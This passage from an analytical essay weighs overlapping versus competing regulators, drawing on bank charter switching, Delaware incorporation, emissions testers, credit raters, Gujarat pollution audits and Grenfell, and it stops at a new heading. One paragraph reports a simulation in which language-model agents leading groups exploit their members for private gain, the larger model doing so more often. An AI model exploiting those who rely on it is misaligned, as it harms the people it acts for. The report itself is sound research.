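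Elinor Ostrom uses London's charge on cars entering the city centre as an example. Representatives of 18 large cities visited London in 2005, and their mayors looked at the results. She cites a report that carbon dioxide levels in the city fell by 20 percent between 2003 and 2006. But the report lists better vehicle technology among the reasons, so the visitors could not credit the whole fall to the charge.

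Regulators have a reason to let others experiment first. Suppose a new rule costs a state 2 to try and has a 50 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 6, for an expected gain of 1. If another state tries the rule first, the state can copy a success at no cost and ignore a failure, for an expected gain of 3. Each state would therefore prefer to wait. Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of law and economics, made this argument about American states in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). Politicians seeking reelection have a further reason for caution, because voters may punish them for a failed experiment.

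*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, describes another problem. In its model, districts with different preferences choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. To stop its neighbours from waiting and copying it, a district picks a policy that suits them badly. The neighbours then have to run their own experiments, but their policies end up too different, so the districts learn less from one another.

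Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the central government to let districts experiment first and choose a common policy afterwards. Districts then compete to have their own policy adopted, which gives them a reason both to experiment and to try something the others could accept. In the American dispute over preemption, this implies that overriding state AI laws too early would lose the chance to learn from them, while never choosing among them would remove the states' incentive to design laws that others could copy.

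Overlap weakens the argument that having several regulators lets them test different rules. A fair test needs some firms to follow one rule and others to follow another. If a developer must obey every state's law and sells the same model everywhere, it may apply the strictest rule to all its customers, and the laxer states won't learn how their own rules would have worked. Catastrophes are also too rare for states to compare how well their rules prevent them. Regulators could still learn from one another which rules companies obey, how much those rules cost and which tests find flaws.

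### Paying twice and passing the buck

The most obvious objection to overlap is that it duplicates work. Each agency needs its own staff, and firms have to prepare documents for all of them. Several agencies may also demand more in total than a single one would. Overlap is easiest to justify where the second agency does something different, such as testing a model itself after the first has reviewed the developer's paperwork.

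Overlapping powers may be worthwhile despite their drawbacks when a mistake would be disastrous, but only if each regulator stays thorough. An inspector who knows that a colleague will check the same plant has less reason to check it carefully. Farnam Street cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which argues that adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security, partly because guards may slacken when they assume that others will do the job.

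If two regulators each take less care because the other exists, the public can end up paying for both and being no safer than with one careful regulator. Suppose one careful regulator misses 10 percent of dangerous products. If adding a second makes both careless enough to miss 32 percent each, together they also miss 10 percent (0.32²), even if their mistakes are independent. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 10 percent when each misses only about 17 percent.

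Shared power also makes it harder to assign blame. After an accident, each agency can say that the danger was another's responsibility, and voters may not know which official to remove. A law can make responsibility clear by giving one agency the lead on each risk, much as the Illinois villages handled patrols and the county sheriff handled laboratory work. But if the other agencies then stop checking that risk, the backup is lost. To prevent this, the law would have to require each agency to reach and publish its own conclusion, so that the public could see afterwards which ones missed the danger.

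### Polycentric theories of AI oversight

Recent writing on AI repeats most of the claims that polycentric theorists made about cities and the climate. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) holds that overlapping authorities create "resilience through redundancy" and can adapt because they differ. It draws on American federalism and cites Elinor Ostrom's work. Whether redundancy brings resilience depends on how often the authorities make the same mistakes, and the analogy to federalism cannot settle that.

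*From Firms to Computation* (2025) predicts that overlapping jurisdictions will find effective local rules sooner and resist capture, because a lobbyist would have to win over many bodies with the power to say no. It leaves developing standard measures and comparing places to future research. The claim about capture is plausible for overlapping regulators but not for competing ones.

Some writers use "polycentric" to mean something closer to a division of labour. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), developers test their models, the organisations that use them monitor them locally, regulators set and enforce standards, and the public applies pressure. This spreads the work, but if each body does only its own part, nobody repeats the developer's tests. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes communities that already govern AI resources collectively.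 Such examples show that shared control can exist, but showing that it makes AI safer would require a comparison with another arrangement.

The closest thing to an experiment is a simulation of AI agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026). Each agent can work alone or join a group whose leader makes decisions for its members. Members split a fixed cost, so each one's share falls as the group grows, but the leader can exploit them for private gain. The only check is that an exploited member may leave. If the fixed cost is 12, losing one member raises the leader's own share from 4 to 6 in a group of three, but only from 1 to about 1.09 in a group of 12. Beyond a certain size, the threat of members leaving no longer deters the leader from exploiting them.

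Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran simulations with 30 agents, powered by two versions of the language model GPT-6. Several centres of power repeatedly formed but did not last. Groups grew, leaders exploited their members, members left, and new groups formed. The larger model, Sol, began exploiting members more often than the smaller one, Luna, when both faced the same situation.

The simulations examine how AI agents organise themselves when there is competition for members, instead of overlapping powers. What they suggest about regulation depends on who can leave. In the simulations, the members who leave are the ones the leader has harmed, so the threat of leaving protects them. With competing regulators, AI companies can switch to another regulator, but the people at risk cannot.

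*When Decentralization Fails*, from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, proposes putting oversight where the relevant knowledge is. Cancer doctors learn how AI behaves in cancer treatment by using it, and a central regulator can't know this in advance. Medical licensing bodies, insurers and public buyers could each reject a tool they thought unsafe, and AI companies would have to satisfy them all. The proposal draws on Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and irrigation systems, which found that the people who used a resource often governed it well, with several checks backing one another up.

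A reader of the essay pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Farmers who share an irrigation canal want both to use the water and to preserve it, but taxi drivers asked to judge the safety of self-driving cars would have a strong reason to reject them whatever the evidence. A body with relevant knowledge may therefore be too strict if AI threatens its members' jobs, or too lenient if AI raises their profits.

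The Cosmos Institute also limits its proposal to most uses of AI, such as those in hospitals and businesses, which it thinks specialised bodies are best placed to oversee. It thinks that keeping the most powerful models secure from theft and deciding which capabilities are too dangerous to release require coordination by a state or between states. It points to a similar division in eastern Spain, where local associations share out the water in each canal and a tribunal in Valencia has settled disputes between them for at least five centuries.

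## When banks and companies choose their public regulator

American banks can choose between national and state supervisors, which all grade them on the same scale, so researchers can test whether supervisors are easier on banks they might lose. Companies of every kind can also choose which state's company law applies to them, and the best-known defenses of regulatory competition concern this competition among states.

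### How a bank picks its supervisors

A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to a federal regulator. If the bank joins the Federal Reserve System, that regulator is the Federal Reserve. Otherwise it is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Until 2011, a separate federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised savings banks, or thrifts.

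A bank that wants to switch charters needs approval from its new supervisor but not from its old one. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, counted 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003. About 11 percent of banks switched at least once, and a third of the switches followed mergers.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations, according to *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014). The OCC and most state banking departments depend on fees, so losing a large bank can strain their budgets. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue.

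### The same bank under two supervisors

Average ratings don't reliably show which supervisor is stricter, because each oversees a different mix of banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using an examination timetable that banks did not control. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners could alternate in examining the same state bank, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for small banks.

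Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. It covers the bank's capital, loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and stop it from merging or opening branches. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave each bank between 1996 and 2010. This is how the changes in ratings divided between them:

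| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades of banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades of banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

If the two groups had been equally strict, each would have made about half the changes. Both applied identical rules, and their ratings differed most on management, where examiners have the most discretion.

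When the stricter federal examiners took their turn, banks responded by holding more capital and reporting more overdue loans. Their profits fell, but their lending growth did not slow. Some banks began adjusting their accounts two quarters before federal examiners were due, so the true difference between the supervisors may be larger than the ratings suggest.

The ratings alone can't show whether federal examiners were too harsh or state examiners too lenient, but later failures suggest the states were too lenient. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) larger was also 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5. This link held after Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the bank's earlier ratings. They caution that they can't prove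 leniency caused the trouble, and that the best number of problem banks may not be zero, since banks need to take some risks.

State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened the gap between state and federal examiners by about 50 percent. Closing a bank reduces local jobs and lending, which probably matter more to a state official than to a federal one. States that spent less of their budgets on training, or had fewer experienced examiners, were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption explained the leniency. States whose examiners more often went on to jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter.

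These results are stronger evidence of local bias than of a race to the bottom. A state official might protect local jobs even if no bank could switch regulators, while the national deposit insurance fund paid much of the cost of a failure. One result fits competition between regulators. States were more lenient towards large banks, which pay higher fees and can more easily afford to switch. But states may also have been lenient because large banks employ more people and are harder to understand. Agarwal and colleagues say their findings can't directly show whether competing regulators are a good idea.

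State regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, according to a press article reposted under the title *Sumit Agarwal*. The Federal Reserve is one of the supervisors compared, so this is a fair reason to check the work carefully. However, the fixed timetable left the researchers little room to choose cases that favoured the Federal Reserve.

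### When supervisors take turns

The 1994 law also lets researchers compare two kinds of overlap. Before banks joined the rotation, federal and state supervisors both oversaw them in every cycle, and afterwards the supervisors alternated. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision had changed little. The rotating banks began getting better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Their expenses also fell, which was the law's purpose.

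The strictest regulator sets the standard only if it can enforce its demands continuously. Suppose a strict supervisor wants a bank to hold capital worth 12 percent of its assets and a lenient one wants 8 percent. The bank must hold 12 percent if both can enforce their demands all the time, but if they take turns, it can drop towards 8 percent during the lenient supervisor's turn.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners tended to reverse federal downgrades. Rotation might still be sensible if the state made a quick check and federal examiners followed with a thorough one, but a quick check would not explain these reversals. The states were also most lenient in bad times, when banks most needed careful supervision.

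### What happens after a bank switches

Rezende studied banks that switched between national and state charters from 1993 to 2012. Among national banks with a rating of 3, about a third of those that kept their charters received a better rating at their next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks with the same rating, about a third of those that kept their charters improved, compared with about half of those that switched.

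This could mean that supervisors accept only healthy banks, or that banks move when they expect better ratings. To separate these explanations from the effect of switching, Rezende used differences in fees. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank's assets reach $50 million. A bank just above that size has more reason to leave than one just below it, even if the two are equally safe.

Rezende estimated that switching to a state charter cut a typical national bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse from 12 percent to almost zero, and that switching in the other direction cut the chance from 14 percent to almost zero. In simpler estimates that did not use fees, the chance after a switch was 4 or 5 percent. Rezende attributes most of the difference to the form of the statistical model, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

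Ratings improved both for banks that moved to state charters and for banks that moved to national ones, which suggests that supervisors are easier on newcomers, perhaps to attract them. If state supervisors were just more lenient, banks moving to national charters should have received worse ratings. But a new supervisor may also know less about the bank. Silverton Bank moved from the Federal Reserve's supervision to the OCC's in August 2007. OCC examiners found significant weaknesses before the move but left its rating at 2. They did not complete a full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, although the limit was 12 months. They then cut the rating from 2 to 5, and the bank failed in 2009.

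Between 1998 and 2012, banks that had switched regulators in the previous four years had a 0.74 percent chance of failing each year, compared with 0.27 percent for banks with the same ratings that had not switched. Rezende does not conclude that switching caused these failures. When he left ratings out of the comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest effect of switching was therefore to make a bank's rating a worse guide to its safety.

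Rosen (2003) is more favourable to competition, finding in *Is Three a Crowd?* that supervisors seem to specialise, so a bank that changes strategy can do better by moving to one that suits it. Switching also lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life", meaning as little work as possible. Such an examiner might prefer a bank to hold government bonds instead of business loans, which take more effort to check. This is a more concrete version of Baetjer's complaint that monopoly regulators have little reason to do their jobs well. Calomiris (2009) writes that banking historians have traditionally also favoured competition, because supervisors without it may forbid too much.

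In his 2005 study, Rosen excluded switches around the time of a merger and found that banks' returns on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points, about a tenth of their previous average, by the fifth year after a switch. The whole gain came from switches after 1991. Equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses, fell by nearly half a percentage point as a share of assets. But switching did not appear to make banks more likely to fail. Within five years of switching, 1.5 percent of the banks failed, compared with the 1.8 percent that Rosen's model predicted from their condition when they switched.

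Rosen's failure data end in 2004, before the financial crisis. In good times, a bank can earn more because it is better run or because it is taking bigger risks, and the difference may not show until a downturn. Rezende's failure data include the crisis, which makes them more useful for judging safety. Banks may still benefit from leaving an overcautious examiner, as Rosen's evidence suggests, but that evidence does not show that the gains would outweigh the losses over a whole boom and crash.

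### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and the thrift office

The best-known case of a company choosing a more lenient supervisor is Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender. The OCC supervised its national bank, and the Federal Reserve also supervised the company. The OCC had begun to examine Countrywide's property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve was critical of a type of mortgage that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, sometimes less than the interest they owed. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the crisis, report that Countrywide moved to the OTS in 2007 for these reasons. In its application, the company attributed the decision to "several months of strategic analysis", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Tells OCC It Wants to Become a Thrift*.

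Washington Mutual was the largest institution the OTS supervised, with $300 billion in assets. From 2005 to 2008 the bank supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (*Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*). In 2005 the bank decided to replace low-risk, fixed-rate loans with high-risk mortgages that it could sell in bulk on Wall Street.

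The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years. It also found that the bank repeatedly promised to fix the problems and didn't, yet the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The OTS therefore failed more because it was unwilling to act than because it lacked expertise.

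The FDIC was Washington Mutual's backup supervisor and would have to repay depositors if the bank failed, so it had good reason to be strict. But the OTS, the main regulator, resisted and at times obstructed the FDIC's examinations. Overlapping powers are of little use if the main regulator can keep the backup from seeing the evidence. When Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, JPMorgan Chase took over its assets. Agarwal and colleagues write that without that deal, the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund.

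Examiners had identified risky practices at Washington Mutual as early as 2003, which gave the OTS years to act before depositors rushed to withdraw their money. John Reich, who headed the OTS from 2005 to 2009, blamed the bank's failure on the run instead of his agency's supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. The Senate staff concluded that the OTS had long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011). Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over its supervision of federal thrifts the next year.

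### Was competition to blame?

The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* points out that the crisis also hit countries with only one bank supervisor. The British bank Northern Rock, for example, had no choice of supervisor. Among developed countries, only the United States, Germany and Liechtenstein had several bank supervisors, and only the American ones really competed. Competition therefore can't explain the whole crisis, although it could have made supervision worse in the United States.

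The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that supervisors had ample power to protect the financial system in many areas and chose not to use it. According to Rezende, it also found that some institutions had switched regulators to get more lenient treatment. These explanations are compatible, because a supervisor may hesitate to use its powers if it fears losing the bank to another regulator. *Neglect and Inaction*, from the Center for Responsible Lending, an American group that campaigns against abusive lending, argues that the OTS and the OCC had come to see banks as customers.

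Countrywide is good evidence that competition did harm, because the company left supervisors who had begun to object to its practices. Washington Mutual is harder to judge. Its fees gave the OTS a reason to please the bank, but nobody can tell whether the agency would have been tougher on a bank that could not leave. Fees create this kind of pressure mainly when firms can take them elsewhere. Drug companies also pay much of the FDA's costs, but they can't pay another agency to approve their drugs instead.

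Closing the OTS removed one competitor but left banks free to choose between national and state charters. Dodd-Frank made switching harder, and under 2009 guidance, a bank should keep its existing rating when it switches. These rules are a sensible compromise because they let banks switch for convenience but make it harder to escape a bad rating. Many small banks reportedly took state charters after the OTS and the OCC merged. Alix (2026) reports in *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* that more banks are again considering a change, which one lawyer who advises them attributes to growth plans rather than a preference for a particular regulator.

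### Delaware and the price of a share

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. That state's law governs the relationship between the company's managers and shareholders. Delaware has attracted most of the largest companies and depends heavily on the taxes and fees they pay. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that competition for this revenue had caused a race to the bottom. Managers usually decide where to incorporate, so Delaware had an incentive to favour them over shareholders. Cary wanted federal minimum standards.

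Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose governing law protected them poorly. The company would then find it harder to raise money and would be cheaper to take over, so its managers would have reason to choose good law. In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano added that Delaware's dependence on incorporation revenue was an advantage. Companies could trust the state to keep its law up to date because it would lose so much revenue if they left.

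Robert Daines tested this argument in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001). He found that between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies had higher market values, relative to the cost of replacing their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian replied in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that between 1991 and 2002, only small companies had this advantage, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, had none. The evidence for a lasting benefit to shareholders is therefore weak, but the lack of an advantage for large companies does not prove Cary right.

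Delaware's position came under pressure after one of its judges struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move the company to Texas, and Delaware's highest court restored the pay package in December 2025. Other companies, including Dropbox, moved to Nevada. In March 2025 Delaware changed its law to make it easier to protect deals with controlling shareholders from lawsuits, and limited which company records shareholders could demand to see. Supporters of competition can see these changes as a state correcting law that had become too unpredictable, while critics can see them as a state giving powerful shareholders what they wanted because they threatened to leave.

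Share prices may eventually help settle that dispute, because the people at risk are mostly shareholders. But share prices are a poor measure of safety when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a lax rule saves a company $10 million but causes $50 million of harm to its neighbours, and the company expects to pay them only $2 million in damages. The company's value rises by $8 million, so even investors who understood the rule perfectly would pay more for its shares. Yet the company and its neighbours together are $40 million worse off.

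## When firms choose and pay their inspector

A company that dislikes its private inspector can hire a different one next time, whereas a bank that dislikes its supervisor has to apply for a new charter. Pollution auditors, vehicle-testing garages, credit rating agencies and Europe's certifiers of medical devices are all hired this way. Researchers can measure the accuracy of many private inspectors better than that of most regulators, because someone else can retest the same car or chimney, and researchers can see whether a borrower with a good rating defaults.

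### Vehicle tests

Many American states require regular emissions tests and license private garages to do them. The state wants the garages to fail dirty cars, but the owners want their cars to pass. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't win customers by charging less.

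Most stations also repair cars, which is worth far more to them than testing. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee might spend $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of it gross profit for the garage. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. If failing the Jeep cut the chance of keeping its repair business by even 5 percentage points, the garage would lose an average of $55 a year in gross profit, at least twice the price of the test.

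Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 points after Bennett and colleagues allowed for its age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

Stations were not assigned to neighbourhoods at random, so something other than competition might explain the pattern. But 442 stations tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals. The effect also appeared almost entirely in cars that were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this resets some of its self-checks, which then take many miles of driving to complete. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks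 on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and hardly at all for the newer ones. A test that is harder to fake can therefore keep results accurate even when customers can choose their station.

With no rivals nearby, new stations passed a smaller share of cars than established stations did. But their pass rates rose about four times as fast with each additional rival, so they were more lenient than established stations in places with five or more rivals.

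Stricter limits do little if inspectors can get around them. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect of competition in Chile. The government there decides how many companies may run test stations in each area, and the stations may not repair cars. Between 2015 and 2024 it let new competitors into 13 local markets. The study used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare the same vehicle's results at the same station before and after a rival arrived.

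Pass rates at the existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, they rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so the stations rejected about half as many cars. The rise was largest where one station had held a monopoly, and additional competitors had little further effect. This may explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had many stations to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competing stations, they found almost no effect.

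If two competing stations both tested honestly, they would share the same customers as if both cheated, and neither would risk losing its licence. But a lenient station can take customers from an honest one, so each has a reason to relax its tests first. The existing station's pass rates began rising about six months before the new rival opened, perhaps because it wanted a reputation for easy tests. Government agents made surprise visits to stations every week, but pass rates still rose.

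Air monitors in places with a new competitor recorded about 20 percent more fine-particle pollution. That seems a large increase when only roughly five more old cars in every 100 passed, so the finding on pass rates is more convincing. But the pass-rate estimates also become smaller and less precise without an adjustment for each station's long-run trend. Competition had no detectable effect on road accidents. Inspections became 26 percent faster, which could mean either better service or less careful testing.

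Barahona and colleagues would let companies bid for the right to be the only tester in an area. Bidding would keep the price down, and drivers could no longer look for an easy test. Where an area has several testers, the government could instead assign each driver to one and charge for switching.

### Bond ratings and insurer ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower usually pays for it. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this business until a third, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how Moody's and S&P's ratings of American companies and their bonds changed as Fitch gained market share. The ratings rose, moved less closely with the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default.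 Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative.

However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same market, allowing for unmeasured differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. The evidence that competition made company ratings worse is therefore much weaker than the evidence against competing vehicle testers.

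The evidence is less favourable to competition in structured finance, where banks package loans into complex securities. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* studied agencies that entered this market when the older ones had very poor reputations. The new agencies gave higher ratings than the old ones, even though they might have won business by being more careful. There is also some evidence that the older agencies became more generous where the entrants gained more market share.

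The opposite happened when S&P began rating American insurers, a market where A.M. Best had been the only rating agency. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P's standards for a comparable grade were stricter than A.M. Best's, and that S&P attracted insurers that were better than average for their existing A.M. Best grade.

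Suppose insurers with the same A.M. Best grade each have a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. Customers can't tell them apart, so they assume a 0.6 percent chance for every one. An insurer whose true chance is 0.3 percent would gain by paying a stricter agency to show that it is safer, while one at 0.9 percent would rather keep the grade it has. A lenient second agency would be useless to the safer insurer, because the riskier one could get the same rating.

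S&P rated insurers that A.M. Best already rated, so its ratings had to give customers new information. Customers also had good reason to care, since an insurer that fails may not pay their claims. A bond issuer may instead want a rating just high enough to meet an investment fund's rules or a bank's capital requirements. If those rules treat the agencies' ratings as interchangeable, an issuer gains nothing by choosing a stricter agency and may lose a lot.

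The effect also depends on which rival grows. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

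### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on inspectors' pay comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed the system for some factories but not others. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state pollution board. The safeguards were strict on paper, since the board could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

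But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore paid too little to have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to try a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system with four parts:

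- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

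The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked some of these plants too, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' readings with independent readings under both systems.

| Share of readings | Hired auditor | Re-check of same plants | Assigned auditor | Re-check of same plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
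| Just below the limit, all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Just below the limit, particulates in air | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Hired auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the re-checks found. Under the new system the gap was 5 points, about 80 percent smaller. The false readings clustered just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, which was low enough for a plant to appear legal but not so low as to raise suspicion. For particulates, hired auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did.

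Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So even if better auditors joined the new system, that does not explain the results.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

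The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them still exceeded the limit afterwards. These plants also risked the most from an honest report, since the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits would probably have changed little if the board had been unwilling to punish anyone.

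Each plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Random assignment and central payment began together, but the accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants with assigned auditors, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. The bonus therefore probably made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

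The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate at plants that still hired their own auditors, probably because they realised someone might check them there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform needed the others. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe. If the fund paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, a plant could pick a lenient one. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. The researchers put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually learn to collude with the people re-checking them.

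Gujarat's pollution board made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the experimenters belong. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) created a national register of environmental auditors and required their random assignment to projects. However, the rules also mention audits that the company itself assigns, and they leave the method of payment to later guidelines. If these provisions let companies pick and pay their auditors, India could recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

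Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules ban auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit but don't address the conflict that the audit fee creates. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Short-staffed boards will have trouble re-checking auditors' work or acting on what honest auditors report.

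### Building control and Grenfell Tower

Since the 1980s, developers in England have been able to choose whether the local council or an approved private firm checks that their work meets the building regulations. The developer pays a fee either way, so a council can lose work to a private inspector that is quicker, cheaper or easier to satisfy.

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in London, killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response*. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding. The local council's building control department, not a private inspector, had overseen that work. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, who led the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, named the department among the bodies that contributed to the disaster.

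At Grenfell, a public inspector missed the danger in a building that the inspector's own council owned, so the case is not an example of a developer avoiding council inspection by hiring a lenient private firm. Ending private inspection would not by itself have given the council better-trained staff or more time to examine the plans.

The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, still found that private inspectors had a conflict of interest because they needed to attract customers. According to CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report*, a law firm's summary, the industry had come to see building control mainly as a source of help and not as an impartial check. Councils face some of the same pressure to attract customers when a developer can take its next project elsewhere, though they have no owners expecting a profit.

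The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single independent body headed by a construction regulator because responsibility remained scattered even after Parliament reformed building safety law in 2022, according to Gowling WLG's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 report published*. The inquiry also recommended that a panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should carry out building control and whether the work should move to a national authority, according to Osborne Clarke's *The Built Environment*.

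The government accepted the idea of a single regulator in February 2025, but it did not want the regulator to test and certify building products itself, because that would create a new conflict of interest. In January 2026 it moved the existing Building Safety Regulator into a new public body as a step towards the single regulator.

The Building Control Independent Panel has now also reported on commercial inspection, and found fragmentation, conflicts of interest, uneven capacity and inconsistent oversight. Developers of high-rise flats lost their choice of inspector in 2023, when the Building Safety Regulator took over those buildings, but developers of most other buildings can still choose. Many applications to the high-rise regulator then took far longer than its 12-week target, a familiar problem with monopolies.

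### Why kosher certifiers stay strict

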